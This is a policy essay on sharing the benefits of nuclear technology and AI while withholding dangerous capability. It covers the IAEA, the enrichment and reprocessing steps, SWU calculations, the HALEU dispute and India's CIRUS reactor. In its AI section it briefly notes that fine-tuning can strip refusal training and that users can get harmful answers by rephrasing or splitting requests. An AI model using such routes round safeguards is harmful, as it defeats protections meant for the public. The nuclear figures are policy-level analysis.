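# Sharing the benefits of nuclear technology and AI without sharing the dangerous capability

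## Sharing a technology while holding back its dangerous part

Benefit-sharing is the effort to widen international access to a technology's benefits. When a technology can also do great harm, those sharing it have to consider its separability, the extent to which its benefits can be shared without the dangerous capability. Nuclear energy is the oldest large example of sharing such a technology. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna, has helped countries run reactors and treat cancer, while its inspectors check that the nuclear material they monitor is not used in bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer example, and people who want its benefits shared widely often cite the nuclear precedent.

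Most of the danger in nuclear technology comes from two industrial steps, enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Suppliers could therefore try to keep those steps for themselves and share the rest. It is much less clear that AI has a comparable step.

### The bargain of 1953

The IAEA grew out of *Atoms for Peace* (1953), US President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December of that year. Eisenhower conceded that the American monopoly was gone, that the Soviet Union had tested its own devices, and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He therefore proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles contribute part of their uranium and fissionable material to a bank run by an international agency, which would allot it to medicine, farming and electricity for "the power-starved areas of the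 world". The contributing powers would have a little less material for bombs, and other countries would get the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before countries agreed on worldwide inspection.

This plan did not separate the useful technology from its dangerous part, because the fissionable material it offered also goes into bombs. The speech included a promise of special storage to protect the bank from seizure, but almost nothing about what a country might do with material it had withdrawn.

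Three years later, the IAEA's Statute of 1956 set out the recipient's side of the bargain. It requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. In practice, a country asks for help with a project and the agency's Board of Governors weighs the request. If the Board approves, the country signs an agreement promising not to use the help for military purposes and to accept safeguards, meaning the agency's accounting and inspection.

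On paper, the agency has strong powers to enforce those promises. Its inspectors may have access at all times to the places, records and people they need to account for the material. The agency may examine a reactor's design, approve the method for chemically processing used fuel, and require a country to deposit surplus fissionable material with it so that no stockpile builds up. If a country breaks the terms, the Board reports it to the UN Security Council. If the country still fails to correct the breach, the Board can stop the help and call for the return of what the agency or its members supplied.

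The Statute has two weaknesses. First, the agency's duty to check covers only help that passes through it and whatever else governments ask it to cover, so a reactor that one government gave directly to another could fall outside that duty, as India's CIRUS reactor did. Second, the remedy works only for physical things such as uranium, which a supplier can ask to have returned. The Statute also lists the exchange and training of scientists among the agency's functions, and no one can take back what those scientists learn.

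### Fission, isotopes and reactor fuel

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The IAEA's *What are Isotopes?* explains that unstable isotopes, called radioisotopes, give off radiation, which makes them useful in medicine, industry and farming. Research reactors and particle accelerators produce radioisotopes.

Fission is the splitting of a nucleus into two smaller ones. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a reactor, operators keep the reaction steady by sliding neutron-absorbing control rods in and out of the core, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. In a bomb, the reaction grows unchecked. IEEE's *Nuclear energy* equates the energy from fissioning one kilogram of uranium-235 with that from burning two to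 three thousand tonnes of coal.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so fuel makers enrich the uranium. As Idaho National Laboratory's *Nuclear Energy 101* describes, they turn it into a gas and spin it in fast centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. They then press the enriched uranium into pellets and stack them in rods. The same kind of centrifuge can also produce weapons-grade uranium, and most of the work of enriching uranium to that level is already done by the time it is suitable for a power station.

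According to the IAEA's *What is Nuclear Energy?*, fuel lasts three to five years in a reactor. During that time, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, which can also be used in bombs. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing.

A country can therefore generate nuclear power with a reactor, imported fuel and a plan for the waste, without its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Suppliers tried to share what a country needs for power while withholding what it would need to make a bomb.

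### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, summarising research or answering medical questions. Developers train the model to do these tasks instead of programming each ability by hand. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until it produces the right outputs. The final numbers, called weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and alter the model.

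Training an AI model takes compute, the work done by specialised chips, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Altering a finished model is far cheaper. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model a new language or a company's house style. It can also undo some of the developer's training to refuse certain requests.

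There are two main ways to let other people use a model. With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send in requests and get answers. The other way is to publish the weights for anyone to download. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, from the OECD's AI policy observatory, reports that more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others build on) were open-weight in 2025.

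### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing broadly as any effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic or social benefits of AI. It sorts the options into three approaches, which follow the stages of creating an AI product.

- Sharing resources: compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. A group of governments might pool a supercomputer, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries.
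- Sharing access to finished systems, whether through an application, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Price matters here. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.
- Sharing proceeds, which means money. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or companies could sign a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to give away part of any profits above some very high threshold.

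*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in its definition of benefit-sharing, with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of three pillars. Non-proliferation is a reasonable aim for a programme, but putting it in the definition assumes that it is compatible with sharing. Whether it is compatible is the hard question a programme designer has to answer, and the older, simpler definition leaves it open.

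The three approaches are useful for classifying what a donor might give, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous sharing it would be. Downloadable weights and hosted access both count as "access", though downloading the weights gives the recipient the whole model permanently, while hosted access leaves it with the provider. Resources differ in the same way, since a donor can end a grant of time on somebody else's supercomputer but can't simply withdraw chips it has shipped.

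Giving money fully separates the benefits from the dangerous capability, because no technology changes hands. Dennis and colleagues tie the risk of sharing to approaches that widen people's ability to develop or use powerful systems, and a bank transfer by itself does not do that. A government can spend the money on vaccines or roads, but it can also spend it on chips and model access, so the safety of a cash programme depends on what the sellers of those things are willing to sell, and to whom. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis also acknowledge that cash may do little for countries that want a part in developing the technology. Still, anyone proposing to share something riskier ought to be able to explain why the recipient would not be better off with the money.

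### Three questions to ask of any transfer

Separability comes in degrees, and it belongs to a particular transfer more than to a technology as a whole. Three questions bring it out.

1. Can the benefit be delivered without the dangerous step?
2. Can outsiders recognise and police that step?
3. How long, and at what cost, would a recipient need to supply it alone?

If a recipient cannot get the benefit without the dangerous step, the donor cannot share one while withholding the other, and has to weigh the gains against the harms. Many such transfers may still be worthwhile, but they should not be described as safe.

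A step can be easy to recognise but hard to police, or the reverse. Recognising it depends on whether the dangerous activity looks different from the harmless one. Policing it requires someone with the access and authority to look, and a host willing to let them. Governments accept inspectors more readily in a small, specialised industry than in one that runs through the whole economy, because inspectors in an economy-wide industry will see a great deal that is unrelated to the inspection.

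If knowledge spreads, as Eisenhower conceded it would, withholding a technology only delays other countries, so the value of a restriction depends on how long the delay lasts. Holding a determined country back for fifteen years is worth a good deal of diplomatic trouble, but holding it back for six months may not be, particularly if the restriction sours the relationship that made inspection possible.

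### An easy case: a shipped medical isotope

Doctors use technetium-99m in an estimated 85 percent of diagnostic scans in nuclear medicine, according to the OECD's *The Supply of Medical Isotopes* (2019), to look for conditions including cancer, heart disease and dementia. It forms when molybdenum-99 decays, and producers ship the molybdenum in a device called a generator. According to the OECD's *The Tc-99m supply chain is technically complex and characterised by market imperfections*, generators arrive on set days each week, and local pharmacies draw off technetium at least once every working day and prepare each dose on the day of use.

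A hospital can benefit from medical isotopes without the dangerous step of producing them, because the reactor, the uranium and the chemical plant stay with the producer. Nothing in the shipment can sustain a chain reaction, so the hospital has nothing that a weapons inspector would need to count.

Radioactive decay also keeps the arrangement temporary. The fraction of a radioisotope left after a time *t* is 2^(−t/h), where *h* is its half-life. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours, so roughly 3 percent remains after two weeks, which is about the longest a generator lasts. Technetium-99m has a half-life of 6 hours, which the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99/Technetium-99m in Nuclear Medicine* (2018) calls convenient, so only a sixteenth of a dose remains after 24 hours. Recipients therefore cannot build up a reserve. This reassures the supplier, but it means a hospital depends on the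 next delivery for as long as it wants to keep scanning patients.

Isotopes, which were both useful and good publicity, were among the first things the nuclear powers shared. *‘A heart within, a God overhead’*, a history of nuclear medicine in India, recounts how the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to distribute them to European allies, and how they helped repair the image of atomic energy after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

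The case is easy only while the recipient is content with deliveries. A country that wants its own supply needs a research reactor or an accelerator, along with the chemistry, and the IAEA helps countries set these up, from choosing the method to supervising the work. If the country chooses a reactor, it can then irradiate uranium, so the test has to be applied again. Taiwan received both kinds of help. *Competing with the colonial scalpel*, a history of radioactive iodine treatment there, presents the iodine, a cure for overactive thyroids, as a model product of Atoms for Peace. The same programme was also a chance to advance reactor technology with potential military uses.

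### A hard case: a general-purpose model

The benefit and the danger of a leading general-purpose AI model often come from the same ability, so it is hard to share one without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities present in real software. That ability would be useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. The same overlap exists in biology, where several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Developers may be able to remove some narrow pieces of dangerous knowledge, but AI has no obvious counterpart to exporting nuclear fuel while keeping the enrichment plant at home.

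Misuse is hard to recognize for the same reason. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code reads much the same whoever sends it. How well the provider can police misuse depends on how users get access to the model. If the provider hosts the model, it can read requests, block some and close accounts. This works to a degree, though users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking parts. Once the weights are public, the provider can no longer see requests or recall the model, and users can remove its protections more easily.

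Hosted access resembles the technetium generator in that the supplier keeps the means of production and can stop the supply. But technetium poses no risk as a weapon material, whereas a model's answer can itself be dangerous and does not decay as technetium does.

How hard it would be for a recipient to do without the supplier depends heavily on how good a model it needs. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, along with chips and people that few countries have. But almost nobody has to start from scratch. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. If such a model already has the capability a recipient wants, the recipient waits only as long as it takes to download the model and find a computer big enough to run it.

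## Finding the step to withhold in the nuclear fuel cycle

Seven years before Eisenhower's speech, a committee advising the US State Department tried to work out which parts of nuclear technology countries could safely have for themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) is named after Dean Acheson, then the department's second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. It proposed that an international agency run everything dangerous, and that governments, universities and companies be free to do the rest.

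The committee judged activities by their plants and materials, not by the operators' intentions. An activity was safe if, with very little supervision, it physically could not help make a bomb. It was dangerous if it solved, or could solve after minor changes, any of three problems: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning either into a weapon. The committee classed radioactive tracers and small research reactors as safe and, with more hesitation, power reactors running on specially treated fuel. The dangerous activities were mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium in reactors, extracting the plutonium, and researching atomic explosives.

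The committee thought it could draw such a line because nuclear energy depends on uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observes that preventing misuse would be vastly harder if people could get the same energy from clay or iron. But the safe activities still relied on dangerous ones elsewhere. The committee expected the dangerous reactors that made fuel for the safe ones to produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the safe ones produced. It also expected the line to move as the technology changed, and thought that an agency unable to keep redrawing it would not deserve confidence.

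The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan at the United Nations, and the dangerous plants stayed with national governments. From then on, the countries that owned the plants decided what, if anything, to withhold.

### From the mine to the waste

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. A table held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists it as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU, 20 percent uranium-235 or more), 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (LEU, below 20 percent), or 10 tonnes of natural uranium metal.

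| Step | What a civilian user gets | What a weapon maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Raw material for fuel | The same raw material, still 99.3 percent uranium-238 |
| Conversion | Uranium hexafluoride, a gas that centrifuges can process | The same gas |
| Enrichment | Uranium at 3 to 5 percent for a power reactor | Uranium at 90 percent, from the same kind of machine |
| Fuel fabrication | Pellets and rods that fit a particular reactor | Little, without an enrichment plant to process the uranium further |
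| Running a reactor | Heat, electricity, isotopes, neutrons for research | Plutonium, still inside intensely radioactive fuel |
| Storing or burying used fuel | A place for the waste | Nothing until someone reprocesses the fuel |
| Reprocessing | Plutonium and leftover uranium to use as fuel again | Separated plutonium |

Enrichment and reprocessing stand out because each produces material that a weapon maker can use without another large nuclear plant. A country that has a uranium mine, or an ordinary power reactor and its used fuel, still needs one of the two to make a weapon.

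A civilian user also doesn't need to own an enrichment or reprocessing plant. One enrichment plant can supply reactors in many countries. Reprocessing is even easier to give up, because uranium turned out to be more abundant than early planners expected and fresh fuel is cheaper than recycled plutonium. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren describes reprocessing as more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal and protect.

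Some reactors don't need enriched uranium. Canada's CANDU design can run on natural uranium because it uses heavy water, which absorbs very few neutrons, but it still produces plutonium. For reactors like this, including India's CIRUS, reprocessing is the only one of the two steps that a supplier can withhold.

### Denaturing fissile material

The committee's list of safe reactors rested on an idea it called denaturing. Distillers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable. The committee hoped to add an isotope to uranium-235 or plutonium that would make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. Because the added isotope would have the same chemistry as the original, chemical processing could not remove it. Separating the two would take a smaller version of the kind of isotope-separation plant the United States had built at Oak Ridge during the war.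 The committee thought a country that seized denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

Newspaper readers took this to mean that scientists could make nuclear fuel harmless, and within two weeks the government had to correct them. A Department of State press release of 9 April 1946 carried a statement from twelve senior members of the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe. They still expected denaturing to help, but not to provide safety by itself. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, the processing might take only months. The group thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay unless inspectors could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

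For uranium, the idea survives as low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238. Removing the uranium-238 requires an enrichment plant, so the dilution is a strong barrier only if such plants are hard to get, and they became easier to get as centrifuges spread. According to IAEA figures held by the NRC, a country that already has the necessary plants could turn uranium enriched to below 20 percent into bomb components in three to twelve months.

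Plutonium's natural denaturant, plutonium-240, does not make it unusable in weapons. Plutonium-240 builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for years, as it does in a power station. It gives off neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. For decades people in the nuclear industry hoped that this made "reactor-grade" plutonium useless to a weapon maker, but the United States had successfully tested a bomb made with it in 1962. The government made the test public in 1977, and the US Energy Department released further details in 1994. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's later judgement that even a first-generation design would reliably yield at least about a kiloton.

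Some have questioned how closely the plutonium in that test resembled what a modern power reactor discharges. The debate now is mostly about how difficult such a weapon would be to make and how reliable it would be. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, dispute much of what Kemp and colleagues say about uranium, but they accept that reactor-grade plutonium would work in a weapon, though with many technical challenges. They argue that governments have accepted this risk under safeguards because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled power. The IAEA applies its figure of 8 kg to both power-station and weapons-grade plutonium, and a sharing programme would be wise to do the same.

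Uranium from weapons can therefore be diluted into reactor fuel, but plutonium has no comparable diluent. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium to just below 20 percent enrichment for industry, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026). *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports that experts called the plan to supply reactor start-ups risky.

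### How much of the work is already done

An enrichment plant takes in a mass of feed *F* and divides it into a product *P*, which is richer in uranium-235, and a waste stream *W*, called tails, which is poorer. Nothing disappears, so the total uranium and the uranium-235 must both balance. With *x* for the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream:

F = P + W

F·x(feed) = P·x(product) + W·x(tails)

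Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To calculate it, they give each stream a value per kilogram, which Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, defines as

V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

and then take the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(x(product)) + W·V(x(tails)) − F·V(x(feed))

The separative work unit is useful because it indicates the cost of enrichment. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that separative work is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal plant, and so to the equipment and energy the plant needs.

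Take 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent) with tails at 0.3 percent. The balance equations give a feed of (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg, of which 217.25 kg ends up as tails. The three values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.7713 and V(0.00711) = 4.8689. The work is therefore

1.758 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689) ≈ 193 SWU

If the plant stops at 4.5 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, each kilogram takes 6.23 SWU. The owner could later enrich that fuel to 90 percent, leaving the leftovers at the natural level so they can be reused as ordinary feed. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium would then use up 23.6 kg of fuel, which already took 147 SWU to make, or 76 percent of the total.

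The table below applies the same calculation to other stopping points for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90 percent enrichment, that amount is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done | SWU still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 |
| Power-reactor fuel, 4.5% | 655 kg | 76% | 1,280 |
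| Top of the LEU range, 20% | 129 kg | 92% | 430 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 110 |

Enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, as a fuel maker must, takes three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, because most of the uranium-238 has to be removed to get that far. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. A plant that kept all 7 would have to remove about 844 of the others to reach 4.5 percent, and only about 148 more to reach 90 percent.

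The exact share depends on how much uranium-235 is assumed to remain in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Holdren calculates that 71 percent of the work of enriching uranium to 93 percent is done by the time it reaches 5 percent. His figure is 71 percent because he assumes that the second stage, from 5 to 93 percent, also reduces its tails to 0.3 percent, which saves uranium but takes more enrichment work.

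A power station needs far more enrichment than a bomb does. By Holdren's estimate, a large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 5 percent fuel a year, which takes 146,000 SWU, or some 2,900 modern centrifuges running continuously. The same amount of work could produce about 27 significant quantities. A plant just large enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore do the enrichment work for its first bomb in about two weeks starting from natural uranium, or in a little over three days starting from stocked reactor fuel. Rearranging the centrifuges would add to both times. The whole plant draws only about two megawatts, so its electricity use would not reveal it.

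An enrichment plant can also be much too small to fuel a power reactor and still large enough for weapons. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could do an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Its one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000. Holdren calculates that even the lower figure would have been enough for about six bombs a year of the simplest and most wasteful design.

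Civilian and military enrichment therefore differ in degree. The same plant can do both, most of the work is the same, and an owner can move from one to the other by running the uranium through again. *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (Arms Control Association, 2026) links the three large centrifuge plants that China is completing to both its growing power industry and its weapons programme. Because the same machines can serve either purpose, governments end up judging whether to trust the owner. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) points out that the Trump administration insists on no enrichment at all in Iran while apparently tolerating its spread elsewhere.

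The line between civilian and weapons use is much firmer for a country that only buys fuel. It may hold tonnes of uranium that is three-quarters of the way to weapons grade, but it has no machine to enrich it further. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr and takes it back after use, so the reactor gives Iran electricity without requiring either of the dangerous plants. Iran's ability to enrich came from centrifuges it built separately. Fuel supply is the best example in nuclear history of sharing a benefit without the dangerous step, and it works because the supplier keeps the plant. Nearly all of that protection is lost if the recipient has its own plant, even a small one that is honestly civilian.

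### Taking HEU out of research reactors and isotope plants

From the start, suppliers could provide fuel for power stations without providing bomb material, because the stations happened to need only weakly enriched uranium. This was harder with research reactors, whose small cores must produce intense beams of neutrons. Many of them ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), some of it close to weapons grade, so a university that received one of these reactors could also receive bomb material.

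Engineers have since changed that by developing materials that pack much more uranium into each fuel plate. A reactor needs a certain number of uranium-235 atoms in its core. If the enrichment drops from 93 percent to 19.75 percent, the same number of uranium-235 atoms comes with 4.7 times as much uranium in total, and the added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. The denser fuel fits all this into a core of the same size, so a reactor can do much the same science with uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

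Conversion is unfinished and has been slow where performance matters most. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in August 2026 that the NNSA still supplies both HEU and LEU for civilian uses, including research-reactor fuel.

Molybdenum-99, which decays into the technetium that hospitals use in scans, went through a similar change. Producers make it by placing small uranium targets in a reactor and extracting the molybdenum from the fission products. For years they used HEU targets. LEU targets give patients the same isotope, because the molybdenum comes from the fission of uranium-235, which yields the same proportion of it at any enrichment. A producer who switches to LEU has to process more uranium and deal with more waste for each dose. Most large producers have now switched, and the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* lists isotope production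 and research reactors as the main uses today for uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent.

In both cases, people spent money and accepted some inconvenience to make a benefit easier to separate from the dangerous capability. That is encouraging for anyone designing a sharing programme, because the first version of a technology may not be the safest one that can do the job. But both conversions aimed at a point just under 20 percent, where 92 percent of the enrichment work is already done, so they depend on 20 percent being a sensible place to stop.

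### The dispute over fuel just under 20 percent

Uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU (some writers start the range at 10). The world used it in small amounts for decades, but many designers of advanced reactors now want it because richer fuel allows a smaller core that runs longer between refuellings. Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, gives two American examples: TerraPower's Natrium would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, and Oklo's Aurora would use 19.75 percent. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, puts the need at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes per project.

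Kemp and four colleagues, including the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argue that 20 percent was never the true limit for a weapon. They trace the figure to Atoms for Peace. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked the Los Alamos weapons laboratory what fuel it could safely export with research reactors. From the laboratory's evidence, the commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10 percent was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, and that uranium between 10 and 20 percent was usable if there was enough of it. It allowed exports up to 20 percent, provided each recipient got less than a weapon would need. Later American security rules kept the 20 percent limit but dropped the limit on quantity. The reasons are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU was rare at the time, and that regulators expected the industry to run on plutonium, which would have made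 HALEU seem a minor worry by comparison.

They estimate that the practical limit is about 12 percent. If they are right, a single advanced reactor might contain enough fuel for a bomb without further enrichment, and a country holding such fuel could be days away from having one. They asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review, and proposed keeping the enrichment of power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent. Failing that, they would require operators to guard larger stocks of HALEU as strictly as HEU. Operators would then have to prevent theft, whereas now they only have to detect it early.

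The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for over 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It called the "days away" claim inflammatory and unsupported, and argued that any change to the limit should come through the IAEA, because the United States would weaken an international consensus by acting alone. The record is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel pointed out in a response that Maize quotes, it comes from an era of small quantities, and the new reactors would use larger ones. They also noted that the United States had set standards by itself before, including the original limit on quantity. The society is more convincing when it says that the authors had named the limit they wanted before anyone had done the study.

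Cosgrove and Read make a stronger case, arguing that the simple formula behind the 12 percent estimate was meant for much more highly enriched material and, applied without care, would make even 6 percent uranium look like a practical explosive. As far as they know, no weapons laboratory has tested a HALEU bomb. They also reread the testimony of J. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos division head, and found it more cautious than Kemp and colleagues suggest when they cite him. Mark told Congress in 1984 that a device at 10 percent was possible in theory, but that the penalties in its design would be "quite tremendous".

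They also object that Kemp and colleagues barely considered the drawbacks of a lower limit. The claim that many designs could go ahead with modest economic consequences rests on the proceedings of one workshop about very small reactors. Fast reactors, which lack the material that slows neutrons in an ordinary reactor, need uranium enriched above 12 percent just to sustain a chain reaction. Under a lower limit, their builders would have to abandon them or fuel them with plutonium, which could well be worse for non-proliferation. Smaller versions of some high-temperature reactors, valued for shutting down safely without electricity, would also become unviable.

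Nobody without access to classified weapons data can settle whether HALEU can explode without further enrichment. For a fuel-sharing programme, the answer matters little if the recipient has a centrifuge plant or could hide a small one. Starting from 20 percent, one significant quantity takes about a third of the enrichment work that it takes from ordinary reactor fuel, and a fifth of the uranium. If the recipient has no such plant, the answer matters much more, because the safety of selling fuel while keeping the plant depends on the fuel being useless for a weapon without the plant. If Kemp and colleagues are right about HALEU, a supplier who exported it in bulk would be handing over the dangerous capability with the fuel.

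A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2023 that wider use of HALEU could worsen proliferation and security risks, because the material is potentially more attractive for weapons than ordinary fuel. *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025) said the NNSA was finalising plans to commission a new National Academies report on the question. In January 2026 the US Energy Department awarded two companies 900 million dollars each to produce HALEU, but the Arms Control Association reported that November that the rules for producing, transporting and using the fuel commercially in the United States were still being written. An exporter offering a HALEU reactor today can apply the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 condition and send less fuel at any one time than a weapon would need. That would suit a research reactor, but it would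 rule out most of the new power reactors.

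## Checking what peaceful nuclear assistance fed

Withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology works only if the recipient does not build its own plants. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. India had extracted the plutonium in its own plant. Political scientists have since tried to measure how often civil nuclear assistance contributes to a weapons programme, but they disagree, partly because they count different kinds of assistance.

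### India's CIRUS reactor

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor modelled on its NRX reactor at Chalk River. The Indian version, CIRUS, stood at Trombay, near Mumbai, and first sustained a chain reaction in July 1960. It ran on natural uranium, with heavy water from the United States, and produced up to 40 megawatts of heat. India chose to make the fuel itself, so no foreign supplier could threaten to cut off the supply or ask for the used rods back.

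Canada required India to promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract for the heavy water contained the same condition. Neither supplier arranged for IAEA inspection, because the agency's safeguards did not yet exist when Canada made the sale.

India itself built the reprocessing plant that neither government had supplied. In July 1958, two years before CIRUS started up, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru authorised a plant at Trombay that could handle 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Construction began in 1961 and the plant opened in mid-1964. Much of the knowledge behind it was American. The Vitro Corporation of America designed the plant, which used Purex, a process that dissolves used fuel and extracts the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. A supplier gains little by withholding a plant if the recipient can get the design from a company.

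For years it was unclear whether India would build a bomb. It fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. That year Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri approved a project to study underground nuclear explosions, but Vikram Sarabhai, who later took over the nuclear programme, opposed weapons and steered it towards peaceful work. Design work nevertheless continued under the physicist Raja Ramanna. By 1969 India had enough plutonium for one bomb, and in 1972 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised a test device, which only about 75 scientists worked on.

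India set off the device on 18 May 1974 in the Rajasthan desert, using 6 kg of plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and by that description it had kept its promises. The argument sounded less odd at the time because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging. Ramanna abandoned the argument in 1997, when he told an Indian news agency that the device was a bomb and that the test "was not all that peaceful".

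Canada concluded that India's test violated an understanding the two governments had reached in 1971, and it froze its help with two other heavy-water reactors then under construction. The United States decided that India had breached no agreement, and in June it went ahead with a shipment of enriched uranium for the power station at Tarapur. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Huntley, 2005), both suppliers felt misled because they had expected India to use their technology only for civilian power. Supplier governments later formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. CIRUS kept running, with a long break for repairs, until India closed it at the end of 2010 under an agreement with the United States.

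Canada and the United States had asked India to promise a peaceful purpose, and India could claim one for almost anything, including an explosion. If they had instead banned reprocessing the fuel, or required India to let inspectors count the rods, outsiders could have observed whether India complied. India could still have broken such terms, but a breach would have been much harder to dispute afterwards.

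### How much plutonium CIRUS could make

Anyone with the reactor's brochure could have estimated the risk. A reactor running on natural uranium makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, meaning one megawatt sustained for a day. No reactor runs at full power all year, so the estimate also needs a load factor, the share of its maximum output that the reactor actually delivers. With a load factor of 55 percent, CIRUS would make

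40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.55 × 1 gram ≈ 8,000 grams a year

That is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. With a slightly lower yield of 0.9 grams and load factors from 50 to 80 percent, the result ranges from 6.6 to 10.5 kg.

Plutonium production is proportional to the heat a reactor generates, so a similar reactor of 10 megawatts would need about four years to make the same amount, and one of 1 megawatt would need about forty. This calculation does not apply to every research reactor. Reactors with more highly enriched fuel make less plutonium for the same heat, because their fuel contains less of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium.

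India also benefited from the quality of the plutonium, because the operator of a reactor like CIRUS can remove the fuel early, before much plutonium-240 builds up.

The calculation estimates capacity and does not predict how soon a country will have enough material for a bomb. India took nine years from start-up to accumulate enough for its first, partly because its reactors fell short of the expected output and its reprocessing plant opened only in 1964. A donor should still make the calculation before signing, because a research reactor that could produce a significant quantity every year calls for far stricter terms than one that would take decades.

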